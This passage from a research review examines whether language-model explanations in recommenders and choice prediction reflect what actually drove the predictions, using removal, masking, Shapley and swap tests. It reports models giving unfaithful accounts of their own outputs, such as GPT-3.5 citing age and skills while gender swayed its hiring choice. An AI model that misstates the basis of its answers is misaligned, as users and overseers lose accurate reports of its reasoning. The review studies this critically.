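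The two-thirds figure applies only to Google Maps. On hotel, restaurant and film ratings, summaries did far worse than trained explanations. For hotels, the error was 0.1971 with summaries and 0.1733 with explanations, compared with 0.1924 for the best competing system. Wang, Li and Chen give no free-parameter result for these datasets, so the same share can't be calculated. They suggest that preferences are easier to explain within a single category, such as hotels, than across garages, museums and restaurants.

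The RecPIE paper attributes the system's gains to the language model's reasoning ability, partly because models that reason better produced lower errors. But even with explanations written by GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little ability to reason, the error on Google Maps was 0.3045, lower than that of all 21 competing systems, the best of which reached 0.3077. Good reasoning may help, but much of the benefit on this dataset doesn't seem to require it.

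For Reason4Rec, which writes a paragraph of reasons before predicting a rating, Fang and colleagues report a lower root mean squared error than eight other systems on music, book and Yelp ratings. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower mean absolute error on music, at 0.5197 against 0.5442, although it made more large mistakes. These systems differ in too many ways to reveal what the reasons contribute. A more useful comparison keeps most of the system and changes only the reasons:

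| Reasons used to train the system | Music, mean absolute error | Books, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5529 | 0.6225 |
| The customer's own review of the item | 0.5825 | 0.6376 |
| ChatGPT's reasons, inferred from that review | 0.5723 | 0.6306 |
| ChatGPT's reasons, inferred from the history | 0.5640 | 0.6305 |
| ChatGPT's reasons after filtering (Reason4Rec) | 0.5442 | 0.6029 |

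Filtered reasons cut the error by about 1.6% on music and 3.1% on books. The other three kinds did worse than no reasons, and the customers' own words did worst. Fang and colleagues sensibly explain that reviews often mention preferences that appear nowhere in the customer's history, so a model trained on them learns to assert things it cannot know. The sunscreen shopper's discount is one such reason, since it is true but her four earlier purchases give no sign of it.

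Park and colleagues report results for their rationale-first recommender on Amazon purchases of groceries and office products, although their abstract names fashion and scientific products. For groceries, the model ranked the item the customer bought first among the candidates 6.83% of the time, against 6.57% for the best competitor, a language-model recommender called S-DPO. For office products, the figures were 5.14% and 3.15%. S-DPO scored slightly higher on groceries by NDCG over the top five items, 12.91 to 12.58.

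Park and colleagues also compared three versions of their own system. The full version was trained on rationales and wrote them before recommending. The second was trained on rationales but named only the item when tested, and the third was trained without rationales but had to write them when tested. The full version performed best in both product categories, but the other two were tested on a different form of output from the one they were trained to produce. The comparison lacks a version with no rationales in training or testing, which would show whether rationales help at all. The competing recommenders are only a partial substitute, since their training differs in other ways too.

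### Choices between gambles

The clearest case of reasons that add no accuracy comes from psychology. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how people choose between gambles. In one problem, A pays $27 for certain, and B pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10%. The model predicts what share of people choose B. It might reason that B is worth $31.70 on average, but that some people will prefer a sure amount.

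Zhu and colleagues used 13,102 such problems for training and 1,462 for testing. For each training problem, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 12 attempts, each with its reasoning followed by a prediction. The main reward for an attempt was

R = 1 − |predicted share − actual share|

so if 71% of people chose B and the model predicted 60%, it earned 0.89. A smaller bonus encouraged the model to put the prediction after the reasoning. As in RecPIE, nothing in the reward measured whether the reasoning was true. Two other versions of the same model learned to give the shares directly, without writing any reasoning.

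All three versions predicted about equally well. The mean squared error was 0.0148 with reasoning, and 0.0144 and 0.0155 without it, or typical errors of about 12 percentage points. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the measurements are precise enough to rule out a large benefit from reasoning. An earlier neural network that uses only the numbers and writes no text had reached a lower error, 0.0113. With a weaker base model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, the reasoning version did significantly worse than the other two, which predicted about as well as the larger Qwen models. The reasoning version failed to calculate the average payoffs in its reasoning.

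Zhu and colleagues treat equal accuracy as a success because their model explains its predictions without making them less accurate. This is convenient, but if a model can predict just as well without the explanation, its accuracy gives no reason to believe that people think in the way the explanation describes. The predictions are also for groups. If 71% of people choose B, some may do so for the higher average payoff and others because they like a long shot, so a single explanation can't give everyone's reason.

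All five studies rely on models that are now old. Their systems use Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B, Gemma 2 and 3, and the Llama 3 family, which date from 2023 to early 2025. Wang, Li and Chen had access to Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, but kept Llama 3.1 as RecPIE's explainer because they wanted an open model that a company could train and run on its own machines. Fang and colleagues tried the more recent DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 for summarising reviews and got much the same summaries as from ChatGPT, but that doesn't test the reasons. Current models would surely score higher. It's harder to say whether reasons would help them more, because stronger explainers lowered RecPIE's errors but a stronger predictor may need less help.

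### Why accuracy might rise

A reason that a model writes from a shopper's history can't contain any fact about her that the history lacks. Let X be everything the predictor receives, Y the person's choice and E the explanation. The conditional mutual information I(Y; E | X) measures how much E reveals about Y to someone who already has X. If a model writes E from X alone, then

I(Y; E | X) = 0

because any randomness in its wording is unrelated to what she chose. A perfect predictor would gain nothing from E. Real predictors can gain because they learn from limited data, and a language model can supply connections, like the one between oranges and orange juice, that they have not yet learned.

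Explanations seem to make up for missing training data. RecPIE trained on a quarter of the data still beat the best competitor trained on all of it. Zhu and colleagues had thousands of problems that all took the same simple form, and explanations did not improve prediction in that experiment.

Several more specific mechanisms could produce a gain without true reasons.

A model that writes 500 words before answering performs many more steps of calculation than one that answers at once, so giving reasons might help mainly by allowing additional computation. Researchers could test this by replacing the reason with irrelevant text of the same length, but none of the five studies reports such a test. Fang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that length isn't enough. Versions of Reason4Rec that wrote their reasoning and rating in a single pass also wrote before predicting, but they made larger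 errors than the full system.

An explanation can improve prediction by restating useful facts in a form that the predictor handles better, or by adding information from elsewhere in the system. RecPIE's explainer receives the customer's soft prompt, which reflects what similar customers liked. When Wang, Li and Chen removed this prompt from the explainer, the error rose from 0.2976 to 0.3041, removing about two thirds of the gain over free parameters. So the explanations help partly because they pass on information about other customers' tastes. The history summary also controls for this mechanism, since it supplies relevant text without giving a reason for the particular choice.

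**Regularisation** is anything that stops a model from fitting accidents in its training data. Learning to write reasons as well as name products may help a model learn patterns that generalise better, even if it never uses the reasons afterwards. If so, a model trained with reasons should keep its advantage when it predicts without them. Park and colleagues found that it did worse, which counts against regularisation as the full explanation. The test would be more convincing if they had trained the model to predict both with and without reasons.

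**Leaks of the answer.** If the writer of a reason already knows the outcome, the reason can reveal it. Fang and colleagues measured how large this effect can be, although they were testing something else. They gave their filter, a model that predicts ratings from text, two kinds of reasons written by ChatGPT. For the first kind, ChatGPT saw only summaries of the customer's and the item's histories. For the second, it also saw the true rating and was told not to mention it. With the second kind, the filter's mean absolute error fell from 0.7257 to 0.4879 on music, about a third, and by about a quarter on books. The reasons became much more useful for prediction even though the rating told ChatGPT only how much the customers liked the items, not why.

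The next table matches each rival explanation with a control that would test it.

| Rival explanation | Control | Which of the five studies ran it |
|---|---|---|
| More capacity | Put adjustable numbers in place of the text | Wang, Li and Chen |
| Extra computation | Put irrelevant text of equal length in place of the reason | None |
| Richer text | Give the same facts without a reason | Wang, Li and Chen, with history summaries |
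| Regularisation | Train with reasons, predict without them | Park and colleagues, in part |
| Leaked answers | Have the writer work without the outcome | Fang and colleagues, whose unfiltered reasons did worse than none |
| Generic text that would suit anyone | Swap reasons between people | None |
| Plausible but false reasons | Substitute fluent reasons known to be false | None |

The closest experiment to a swap is in the gambling study, where Zhu and colleagues exchanged reasoning between the original model and the trained one, and also tried the reasoning of the other two versions. They conclude that training improved the reasoning and that better reasoning contributes to accuracy. This is evidence that the reasoning text affects the prediction, but the experiment doesn't test whether reasoning about a different problem, or a false account of the same one, would have worked as well.

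### From a useful reason to a true one

A swap between people would test whether the personal content matters. Suppose a researcher gives the sunscreen shopper's reasons to the model when it predicts a stranger's purchases, and the stranger's reasons when it predicts hers. If accuracy stays the same, the reasons are generic and can hardly describe either person. If accuracy falls, the content does matter, but it might still be a correlate, like the habit of shopping after midnight. Passing this test is necessary for an argument from accuracy to truth, and it isn't enough. (A survey experiment about sunscreen, covered later, did shuffle reasons between respondents.)

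Substituting false reasons is a harder test to pass. The substitute should keep the person, the product, the verdict and the length, and change only the motive. For example, "you prefer natural ingredients" might become "you prefer lotions that don't feel greasy". If both reasons predict equally well, accuracy can't show which is true. But being sure that the substitute is false requires knowing the true motive, which shopping data don't contain.

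RecPIE provides some evidence that different explanations can be equally useful for prediction. Its errors were 0.2999, 0.3001 and 0.3003 with Llama 3, Mixtral-8×7B and Qwen2-7B, respectively, as the explainer. The three models presumably wrote different explanations, but the errors are too close to favor any of them. Prompting the explainer to write one sentence in a fixed form also made no significant difference. Wang, Li and Chen present both results as findings about accuracy, but the results also bear on whether the explanations are true. If two explanations give different motives for the same visit and predict it equally well, at most one of them can be a complete account of why the person went.

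Wang, Li and Chen offer a better argument for a link between usefulness and truth. They suggest that true reasons hold up better in unfamiliar situations, and their results fit this. RecPIE's error was 3.1% lower than the best competitor's for familiar customers and places, but 6.3% lower for new customers, and 5.0% lower when they trained it on Mountain View, California, and tested it in Wyoming.

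However, general knowledge also transfers to new customers and regions. The network has no learned embedding for a new customer and uses a generic one, while the language model can still read the names of the places the customer visited and infer that someone who visits three sushi bars will probably like a fourth. That inference will also work in Wyoming, even if the customer only goes where a colleague chooses. Some of the competing systems also read the names, so the names alone don't explain RecPIE's lead. But a rule that holds for most people can improve predictions everywhere without being the reason for any one person's visit.

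Zhu and colleagues ran the most informative test of the link, because they knew the true process behind the choices. They replaced the human choices with those of a simple program that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, then trained the model again. Its reasoning shifted towards the correct explanation, calculating and comparing averages. So rewarding accurate predictions can make explanations more accurate too, at least when the process is simple and the training data cover it thoroughly. But the model still occasionally mentioned risk aversion, although the program had none. Zhu and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompt still described human choices. A false reason that doesn't spoil the prediction doesn't lower the reward, so training does little to remove it.

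When the model explained real people's choices, average payoffs and risk aversion each made up roughly a third of its stated mechanisms. Zhu and colleagues suggest that theorists should therefore pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a model whose explanations didn't improve its predictions. They also say that this kind of training probably brings out theories the base model already contains, and they doubt that a model trained before prospect theory existed would have discovered it. Prospect theory is the best-known psychological account of risky choice. How often a mechanism appears may depend on how much the base model's training data covered it, as well as on how people choose.

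A reason that doesn't improve prediction can still be true, like the sunscreen shopper's discount. Keeping only the reasons that improve predictions will tend to retain those that fit a person's habits and discard those that depend on a passing circumstance, even when that circumstance decided the choice.

Prediction is much better evidence about reasons when someone changes the conditions, as a shop does when it varies prices at random. "She buys because of the discount" and "she buys natural products" then lead to different predictions about who will still buy at full price. The gambling data have some of this advantage because researchers set the payoffs and probabilities. A model that predicts well across thousands of such problems has learned something about how payoffs affect choices on average. The shopping and rating studies predict what people did under existing prices, rankings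 and moods, so it can be impossible to tell from them what caused a choice and what was only correlated with it.

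## Removal and masking tests on recommenders

Researchers can test a recommender's rationales directly by changing its inputs and rerunning it. If a rationale cites an input that drove the prediction, removing that input should change the prediction. Several groups have built tests on this idea since 2022. In some of these tests, researchers rerun a different model, so a good result is little evidence of how the model that wrote the rationale reached its own answer.

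### Deleting items and retraining

Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, define a test for explanations such as "We recommend this film because you watched these three". A researcher deletes the cited films from the user's history and retrains the recommender. Under their definition, the cited films explain the recommendation if the recommended film no longer ranks first.

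They also give a score for how close an explanation comes to meeting the definition:

CF = max f(u, j; θ′) − f(u, i; θ′), with the maximum taken over all items j other than i

Here θ′ is the retrained model, i is the item recommended before retraining, and f is the predicted score for user u, scaled from 0 to 1. If the film scores 0.70 after retraining and its best rival scores 0.75, CF is 0.05 and the rival replaces the film as the top recommendation. If the best rival scores 0.60, CF is −0.10 and the film remains the top recommendation.

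This test doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounds right, but it can detect only causes in the user's history. The sunscreen topped the shopper's list because of that month's sales. If a researcher deleted all four of her skincare purchases and retrained the model, the sunscreen would stay at the top. The test would rule out those purchases as the explanation, but it could never confirm that the sunscreen was recommended because it was a best seller.

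Under this definition, a deleted film can also displace the original recommendation even if it had no influence on that recommendation. Recommenders usually leave out films that the user has already seen, so a deleted film becomes available to recommend again, and Yao and colleagues count it among the rivals. If someone loved *Taken* and a researcher deletes it from their history, the retrained model might well rank *Taken* first. Leaving deleted films out of the comparison would avoid this.

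Retraining takes a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues used a small model and about 101,000 film ratings, and they also tried a less demanding version that readjusts only the numbers representing users. They acknowledge that even partial retraining could require too much computation for a large system. Most later tests leave the trained model unchanged and alter only its input. These tests measure how a trained model uses an input, which can differ from what it learned from the same data during training.

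To see whether people like explanations that pass the test, Yao and colleagues surveyed 400 people and kept 384 responses. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand why the system recommended the film. Explanations with the highest CF scores averaged 4.12 out of 5, against 3.57 for those with the lowest. But the participants' ratings correlated more strongly with shared genres (0.46) than with the CF score (0.37). One participant wrote, "The genres are matched. I can understand it." The recommender, however, had learned only from film ratings and had never received a film's genre.

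### Masking the features that a rationale cites

Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, ran a masking test on grocery recommendations at Walmart. The task is to predict which previously bought products will be in a customer's next order. For each customer and product, the researchers calculated 28 features from past orders, covering how regularly, often and recently the customer bought the product, the customer's general shopping habits, and the product's popularity.

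A language model, either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the features as a written "evidence card". It returns a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the customer is to buy the product again, names exactly three features as its strongest evidence, and writes a short explanation for the customer. Separately, Cao and colleagues trained two conventional rankers on the same 28 features. One was XGBoost, the tree-based method, and the other was a plain neural network. The test then works as follows:

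1. For each customer and product, take the three features that the language model cited.
2. Replace each one with its median value in the training data.
3. Have a ranker score the products again using the altered values.
4. Compare the accuracy of the new ranking with that of the old one, using what the customer went on to buy.

The result is the masking gap:

Δ = M(f(x)) − M(f(x̃))

where f is the ranker, x the original features, x̃ the features after masking, and M a measure of accuracy such as NDCG. On data from Instacart, a grocery delivery service, masking GPT-4o's choices lowered XGBoost's NDCG over the top five products from 0.696 to 0.650, a gap of 0.046.

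For comparison, Cao and colleagues masked three features at random and, separately, the three picked by standard attribution methods, which have access to a ranker's workings. They used SHAP for XGBoost and integrated gradients for the neural network. Integrated gradients adds up how strongly the output responds to each input as the inputs move from a baseline to their actual values. The test covered 100 customers in each of three datasets: Instacart, a second public grocery dataset called DC, and private data from an internal grocery platform. The table gives the gaps for NDCG over the top five products.

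| Data | Ranker | Random | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | XGBoost | −0.007 | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| Instacart | Neural network | −0.006 | −0.010 | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| DC | XGBoost | 0.007 | −0.015 | −0.032 | 0.084 | 0.112 |
| DC | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.152 |
| Private | XGBoost | 0.019 | 0.074 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.147 |
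| Private | Neural network | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.084 | 0.092 |

On Instacart, the features that GPT-4o cited were informative. With XGBoost, they slightly outperformed SHAP's choices, though so small a lead means little with 100 customers. On DC, masking GPT-4o's choices improved XGBoost's ranking from 0.653 to 0.685. Masking the features chosen by SHAP or integrated gradients made rankings much worse, so the card contained useful evidence that GPT-4o failed to cite. With the neural network on the private data, GPT-4o's choices did no better than random ones.

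Cao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that DC may be harder because it has only 910 products and its customers have shorter histories, averaging 9.8 products against 64.6 on Instacart. Whatever the cause, a shop could not have used the Instacart results to judge whether to trust the same model's reasons on DC.

A second version of the GPT-4o prompt added percentiles to show whether a value was high or low for that customer. Across nine accuracy measures and two rankers, this version increased all 18 gaps on the private data, but only 7 of 18 on Instacart and 8 of 18 on DC. GPT-4o's own ranking of the private data got worse, with NDCG falling from 0.624 to 0.560. The model cited better evidence there but predicted less accurately, which is another reason not to judge rationales by prediction accuracy.

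### Accurate sentences about the wrong evidence

Cao and colleagues also checked whether 3,599 of the Instacart explanations matched the evidence the language model had cited. The numbers agreed almost perfectly, with a consistency of 0.996. The model had cited about 95% of the kinds of evidence the explanations mentioned, but the explanations left out about a quarter of what the model had cited.

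The text can be this accurate even when the choice of evidence is unreliable, because copying a fact is easier than choosing the right one. The card lists that the customer bought milk in four of the last six orders, and the model only has to repeat it. Judging whether that fact predicts the next order better than the other 27 requires information about how these customers behave, which a card for one customer and one product doesn't contain. The accuracy check has the same weakness as Mehta's database lookup, described earlier, because a statement can be correct without having affected the prediction. Cao and colleagues ran the check only on Instacart, the dataset on which GPT-4o chose its evidence best.

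The masking gap measures lost accuracy, not how far the scores moved. Masking a feature that misled the ranker improves the ranking and makes the gap negative, even though the feature influenced the prediction. GPT-4o's negative result on DC therefore doesn't prove that XGBoost ignored the cited features. Reporting the change in scores alongside the change in accuracy would separate a feature's influence from its usefulness.

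Correlated features cause a different error. The card lists purchases over the last 30, 60 and 90 days. If GPT-4o cites the 30-day count and the researchers mask it, the ranker can recover most of the information from the other two, and the gap will be small even if recent purchases drove the prediction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this shrinks the gaps, but it may not shrink them all equally. In their published prompt, they instruct the language model to pick the more direct of two redundant features. SHAP has no such rule, so two of its three picks can be near-duplicates, and masking both removes more of the shared information. Part of GPT-4o's disadvantage may therefore come from following the prompt. Masking related features together would be a fairer test.

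Masking can also produce impossible customer records. Suppose someone bought milk two days ago, in their most recent order. Replacing "days since last purchase" with a median of 30 produces a card on which milk was in the latest order but the customer hasn't bought it for a month. No such case appeared in the ranker's training data, so its response may reflect the contradiction instead of the missing information. The features also include department numbers, so replacing one with the median just substitutes a different department. Random masking creates contradictions too, and it barely reduced performance on the two public datasets in the table, so strange inputs alone probably don't explain the larger gaps. Random masking is only a partial control, though, because it often picks features that the rankers barely use.

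These results do not show how GPT-4o arrived at its own score. GPT-4o had no access to the rankers, which did not receive its text. A large gap means that GPT-4o cited features that help other models predict future purchases, but it could have based its own score on something else. To test what GPT-4o's score depends on, researchers would have to mask the cited features on the evidence card and ask it for a new score. Cao and colleagues say that their test establishes neither the model's internal reasoning nor the causes of purchases. The test is still a sensible check for a shop that wants a language model to explain another model's ranking, as in LLMXRec, where the explainer has no access to the ranker.

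### Removing the places that an explanation mentions

RecPIE writes explanations and feeds them to the network that predicts a customer's rating, so the explanations can be tested on that same network. Wang, Li and Chen did this by deleting places from the customer's history, some named in the explanation and some not. If the explanation describes what the network relied on, deleting a place it names should change the predicted rating more than deleting one it doesn't name.

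Let H be the history, Z the explanation and ŷ the predicted rating. For each mentioned place h, the test computes

|ŷ(H without h, Z) − ŷ(H, Z)|

and averages the result over all mentioned places and all customers to get D_mention. D_other is the same average for unmentioned places, picked at random from the same histories. The final score is D_mention / D_other. An explainer that named places at random would score about 1.

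In one of the paper's examples, RecPIE recommends a Japanese tapas restaurant to a customer whose recent visits include Joy Sushi, Yugen Ramen, a supermarket and a burger restaurant. Its explanation mentions Joy Sushi and Yugen Ramen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predicted rating is 4.50. It falls to 4.30 without Joy Sushi and to 4.36 without Yugen Ramen, an average change of 0.17. It falls to 4.41 without the supermarket and to 4.39 without the burger restaurant, an average change of 0.10, so the ratio of the first average to the second is 1.7.

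RecPIE's ratio was 1.71. The four rival systems scored 1.49 (TallRec), 1.35 (ExpCTR), 1.16 (LLM2ER-EQR) and 1.04 (PETER), so PETER's explanations were barely better than naming places at random. This test is better evidence of model-side faithfulness than the Walmart study, because Wang, Li and Chen reran the predictor whose predictions the explanations accompany.

An explainer that knew nothing about the network could still guess some of the places that mattered, because recommenders tend to rely on places similar to the candidate. For a Japanese tapas restaurant, it could guess a sushi bar and a ramen shop. Wang, Li and Chen picked four cases with links this obvious, and RecPIE and all four rivals named at least one relevant place in each. Comparing each mentioned place with an unmentioned one that resembles the candidate equally well would show whether RecPIE's explanations are better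 than a good guess.

The test also holds the explanation fixed. When Joy Sushi is removed from the history, the network still receives its name in the explanation, so the measured change probably understates the place's full influence. Because the formula uses absolute values, an explanation would pass even if it said a visit counted in the restaurant's favour when that visit had lowered the rating. The paper reports only the ratio, so the underlying changes could be large or tiny. Wang, Li and Chen call each of their model-side tests a necessary condition for faithfulness, which seems right.

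### Testing preferences in every combination

Deleting one item at a time can miss an item's influence when another item is enough to produce the same recommendation, as with the sunscreen discount and the friend's advice. Suppose a language model recommends *Interstellar* to anyone who likes either *Alien* or *Blade Runner*, and a user likes both. The model will still recommend *Interstellar* if only one of the two films is deleted.

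Silva (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Explainable Recommender Systems*, a master's dissertation at the Federal University of Campina Grande in Brazil, used a method that handles this. Four language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B) recommended films, songs and books from a list of what a user likes, and explained each recommendation. Silva then gave the models every possible subset of the list and recorded whether the same recommendation appeared. The importance of preference i is its Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP usually approximates:

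φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S of the n preferences that leaves out i. f(S) is 1 if the model makes the recommendation when given S and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by C(n − 1, |S|), the number of these subsets that have size |S|, gives each size equal weight.

The user's list could also include *Titanic*, which does not affect the outcome. *Alien* then changes the outcome when the rest of the list is empty (weight 1) and when it contains only *Titanic* (weight ½), but not when it contains *Blade Runner*. Its value is therefore (1 + ½) / 3 = 0.5. *Blade Runner* also gets 0.5, and *Titanic* gets 0.

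Silva counts a preference as important if its value is above 0.1, and compares the important preferences with those that the explanation cites. If the model explained *Interstellar* by citing *Alien* and *Titanic*, half of the cited films would be important (precision) and the explanation would have cited half of the important ones (recall). Because an explanation can refer to a film without naming it, Silva also had GPT-4o rank the preferences by how much weight each explanation gave them. This catches indirect references, but makes the test depend partly on another model's judgement.

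The explanations often failed, and the results differed noticeably between models and between films, songs and books. Here the same model makes and explains the recommendation, and Silva changes that model's input, so the finding is direct evidence about model-side faithfulness, unlike the Walmart gaps.

The method has two practical limits. Each extra preference doubles the number of subsets, so 6 preferences need 64 prompts and 20 need more than a million. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a recommendation may disappear by chance when a film is removed from the list. Repeating every prompt would help to distinguish chance from the film's influence, but would require even more model runs.

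### Whether the words change with the input

Other tests measure how the explanation changes when the history is altered. In the second of RecPIE's model-side tests, Wang, Li and Chen replaced one place in each customer's history with one that someone else had visited. They then generated a new explanation and a new prediction, and measured the correlation between the size of the change in each. It was 0.798 for RecPIE, 0.801 for TallRec, and between 0.644 and 0.748 for the other systems.

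Faithful explanations should produce a high correlation, but so can simpler causes. RecPIE's explanation is an input to its prediction, so changing the text tends to change the rating. TallRec, a language-model recommender, did just as well, although Wang, Li and Chen simply prompted it for explanations. In both systems, the rating and the text may depend on how unusual the new place is. Swapping one café for another changes little, while swapping a café for a tractor dealer changes both the rating and the text, whether or not the text describes what produced the rating.

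Zhang, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, looked only at the text. They invented 100 users and 200 products, then altered the histories of 20 users in five ways:

- adding random purchases
- shuffling the order of purchases
- adding purchases from categories the user seldom buys
- replacing part of the history with other categories
- deleting ratings, dates or categories

The researchers applied each alteration at five strengths. Four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters explained the same recommended product before and after each alteration. The researchers scored how similar the two explanations were from 0 to 1, based on shared words, keywords and phrases, and on length.

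The average similarity was 0.51, which Zhang and colleagues describe as moderate robustness. But similarity fell only from 0.533 for the mildest alterations to 0.524 for the most severe, a drop of 1.7%. If the alterations caused most of the difference between explanations, heavier ones should have lowered similarity much more. Language models often word the same explanation differently each time, and Zhang and colleagues report no comparison in which a model explained an unchanged history twice. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 0.49 shortfall came from altering the histories.

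Stability is also desirable only when what drove the recommendation stays the same. If that changes, the explanation should change too, so judging stability requires knowing what the recommender did. *RobustExplain* keeps the recommended product fixed and doesn't measure any recommender's response. An explanation that always read "You'll love this" would get a perfect score.

The examples in the paper are more informative than the averages. One model attributed a skincare recommendation to the user's interest in beauty products. After the researchers added some sports purchases to her history, it attributed the same recommendation to her interest in beauty "alongside your active lifestyle preferences". Nothing suggests that sports purchases would lead a recommender to skincare. The model seems to have described whatever was in the history and connected it to the product, as one would expect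 when a prompt asks a language model to link a user's preferences to an item.

### Popularity as an unstated driver

In Silva's formula, the Shapley values for a recommendation always add up to f(everything) − f(nothing), the difference between the model's output with the full list and its output with an empty one. If a language model would recommend *The Shawshank Redemption* to anybody, both terms are 1 and the values add up to 0. An explanation that attributes the recommendation to the user's love of prison dramas is then false about the model, even if the user does love them.

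This may well be common, because language models learn from text in which famous films and books appear far more often than obscure ones. Silva found that the films GPT-3.5 recommended most often tended to have higher ratings on IMDb, a film database, with a correlation of 0.47. Silva interprets this as a sign of popularity bias but calls for more analysis. A high rating doesn't necessarily mean a large audience, though, and a model could also favour highly rated films because they are good.

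Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, argue that a fluent explanation is only a "hallucinated justification" if the item's fame drove the recommendation. Their system, NPRec, tries to separate the two influences before the language model recommends anything. It first collects a pool of guidelines, which are short written statements of what people like. A small neural network then scores how well each guideline g fits a user u and an item i with popularity p. It computes a second score with the user and item blanked out, leaving only popularity, and subtracts it:

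t = f(u, i, p; g) − β f(blank, blank, p; g)

where β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "enjoys acclaimed blockbusters" scores 0.8 for a user, but 0.7 on popularity alone, while "enjoys slow Nordic crime stories" scores 0.6 and 0.1. With β = 1, the results are 0.1 and 0.5, so NPRec uses the second guideline. Li and colleagues trained the network on blanked inputs as well as real ones, so it is less open to the objection about unnatural inputs than the Walmart rankers.

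The system gives the language model the chosen guidelines as instructions and shows the same guidelines to the user as the explanation. Li and colleagues' ablation shows that the guidelines affect what the model recommends. With GPT-3.5 on film data, recall over the top two recommendations was 0.347 with the chosen guidelines, 0.253 without the popularity correction, and 0.193 with random guidelines. The correction helped less on other data, adding only 0.009 on CDs and 0.020 on books. These results don't establish Li and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the explanations are true reflections of how the model made its choice.

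However, a guideline can narrow the choice to crime stories while the model still picks among them by fame. NPRec corrects the guidelines but not the language model's bias toward famous titles. With a small Qwen model, NPRec's top recommendations were more popular on average, on all three datasets, than those of two rival methods for reducing popularity bias in language models. Users may actually like popular items, so this result doesn't prove that fame had an unstated influence on the recommendations. A more direct test would be to give a famous film an invented title, keep its description, and check whether the model still recommends it for the same stated reason.

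### Starting from the deletion and writing the sentence afterwards

A system can find a set of deletions that changes the recommendation and build an explanation from it, instead of testing a finished explanation. ACCENT, a method from 2021, searches for the smallest set of past items whose removal would change the top recommendation. It estimates the effect of each removal without retraining the recommender. For example, the explanation might be that the system recommended *John Wick* because the user liked *Taken* and *The Equalizer*, and would otherwise have recommended *Mean Girls*.

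Often, removing any one of several different sets of items would change the recommendation. Removing *Die Hard* and *Speed* might also change it from *John Wick*, and then both explanations are true. A rationale that cites *Die Hard* is therefore not wrong merely because ACCENT returned *Taken*. A fair test removes whatever the rationale cites and checks the effect, as Yao and colleagues do, instead of comparing the rationale with a single reference answer.

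Someone must also decide which explanation users see. Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, point out that ACCENT tends to select popular films, because films with many viewers have more influence on the model during training. Someone who mostly watches obscure films may therefore get an explanation made up of popular ones. To counter this, they have a language model write a profile of the user, and they drop the past films whose removal changes the profile most. ACCENT then looks for an explanation among the rest.

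On film data, the filter reduced the mismatch in popularity between explanations and users' histories from 0.017 to 0.014, the only statistically significant improvement reported. The share of users for whom ACCENT found no explanation rose from 14.6% to 21.2%. The recommender did not change. If a blockbuster that the user once watched with friends strongly influenced the recommendation, the filter can hide that influence. The remaining explanation may still be a valid counterfactual, but the system has chosen it to suit the user, which makes it more plausible at the expense of some information about the model.

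Counterfactual sets are often too long to show to anyone. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) used seven methods, including ACCENT, to find past films whose removal would push a film recommender's top recommendation out of the top five. The average set ranged from 10 films with ACCENT to 21 with SHAP, even after the researchers discarded sets of more than 50 as failures. They gave a language model up to 20 of the removed films and up to 20 of the remaining ones, and it wrote a one-line summary such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s".

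As in FIRE, the evidence comes from the recommender, and the risk lies in the language model's summary. Cahlik and colleagues measured it with two scores:

- Correctness is the share of removed films that the summary fits.
- Informativeness is correctness minus the share of remaining films that it fits. A summary that fits everything the user has watched therefore scores about 0.

After being trained to write better summaries, the language models scored between 0.32 and 0.52 for correctness and between 0.08 and 0.22 for informativeness. In the most informative setting, the average summary fitted half of the removed films and 28% of the others. One summary, "Comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", fitted a quarter of the removed films and 45% of the remaining ones, so it described the films outside the explanation better than those in it.

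Cahlik and colleagues conclude that summaries can make counterfactual explanations more accessible without losing their causal grounding, but the scores don't support that much confidence. The summaries were limited partly because the language model received only genres and release years. The researchers withheld titles so that it could not draw on information about the films from its training, which also prevented it from writing "heist films" or "films with the same director". The larger problem is that they did not test what the summaries imply. Removing the original 10 or 20 films changes the recommendation, and a user who reads "comedy and drama films from 1990s" will assume that removing those would change it too. Testing this would require deleting every film in the history that fits the description and running the recommender again.

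## Tests of language models explaining their own answers

In most of the tests above, a language model explained a prediction that another model had made. A model's explanation of its own prediction may be no more accurate, because the model writes it the way it writes anything else, and training usually rewards explanations that people like, whether or not they match what produced the answer. Silva's film, song and book recommendations suggest this problem, since the models often cited preferences that had made no difference. The most detailed tests of such explanations use hiring, medical and other multiple-choice questions, and similar methods would work on many predicted choices.

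### Comparing what matters with what the model mentions

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Gender clearly affected the choice, but the model's explanations cited age, skills and personality and never mentioned gender.

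Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a general method:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and sorts them into broad categories.
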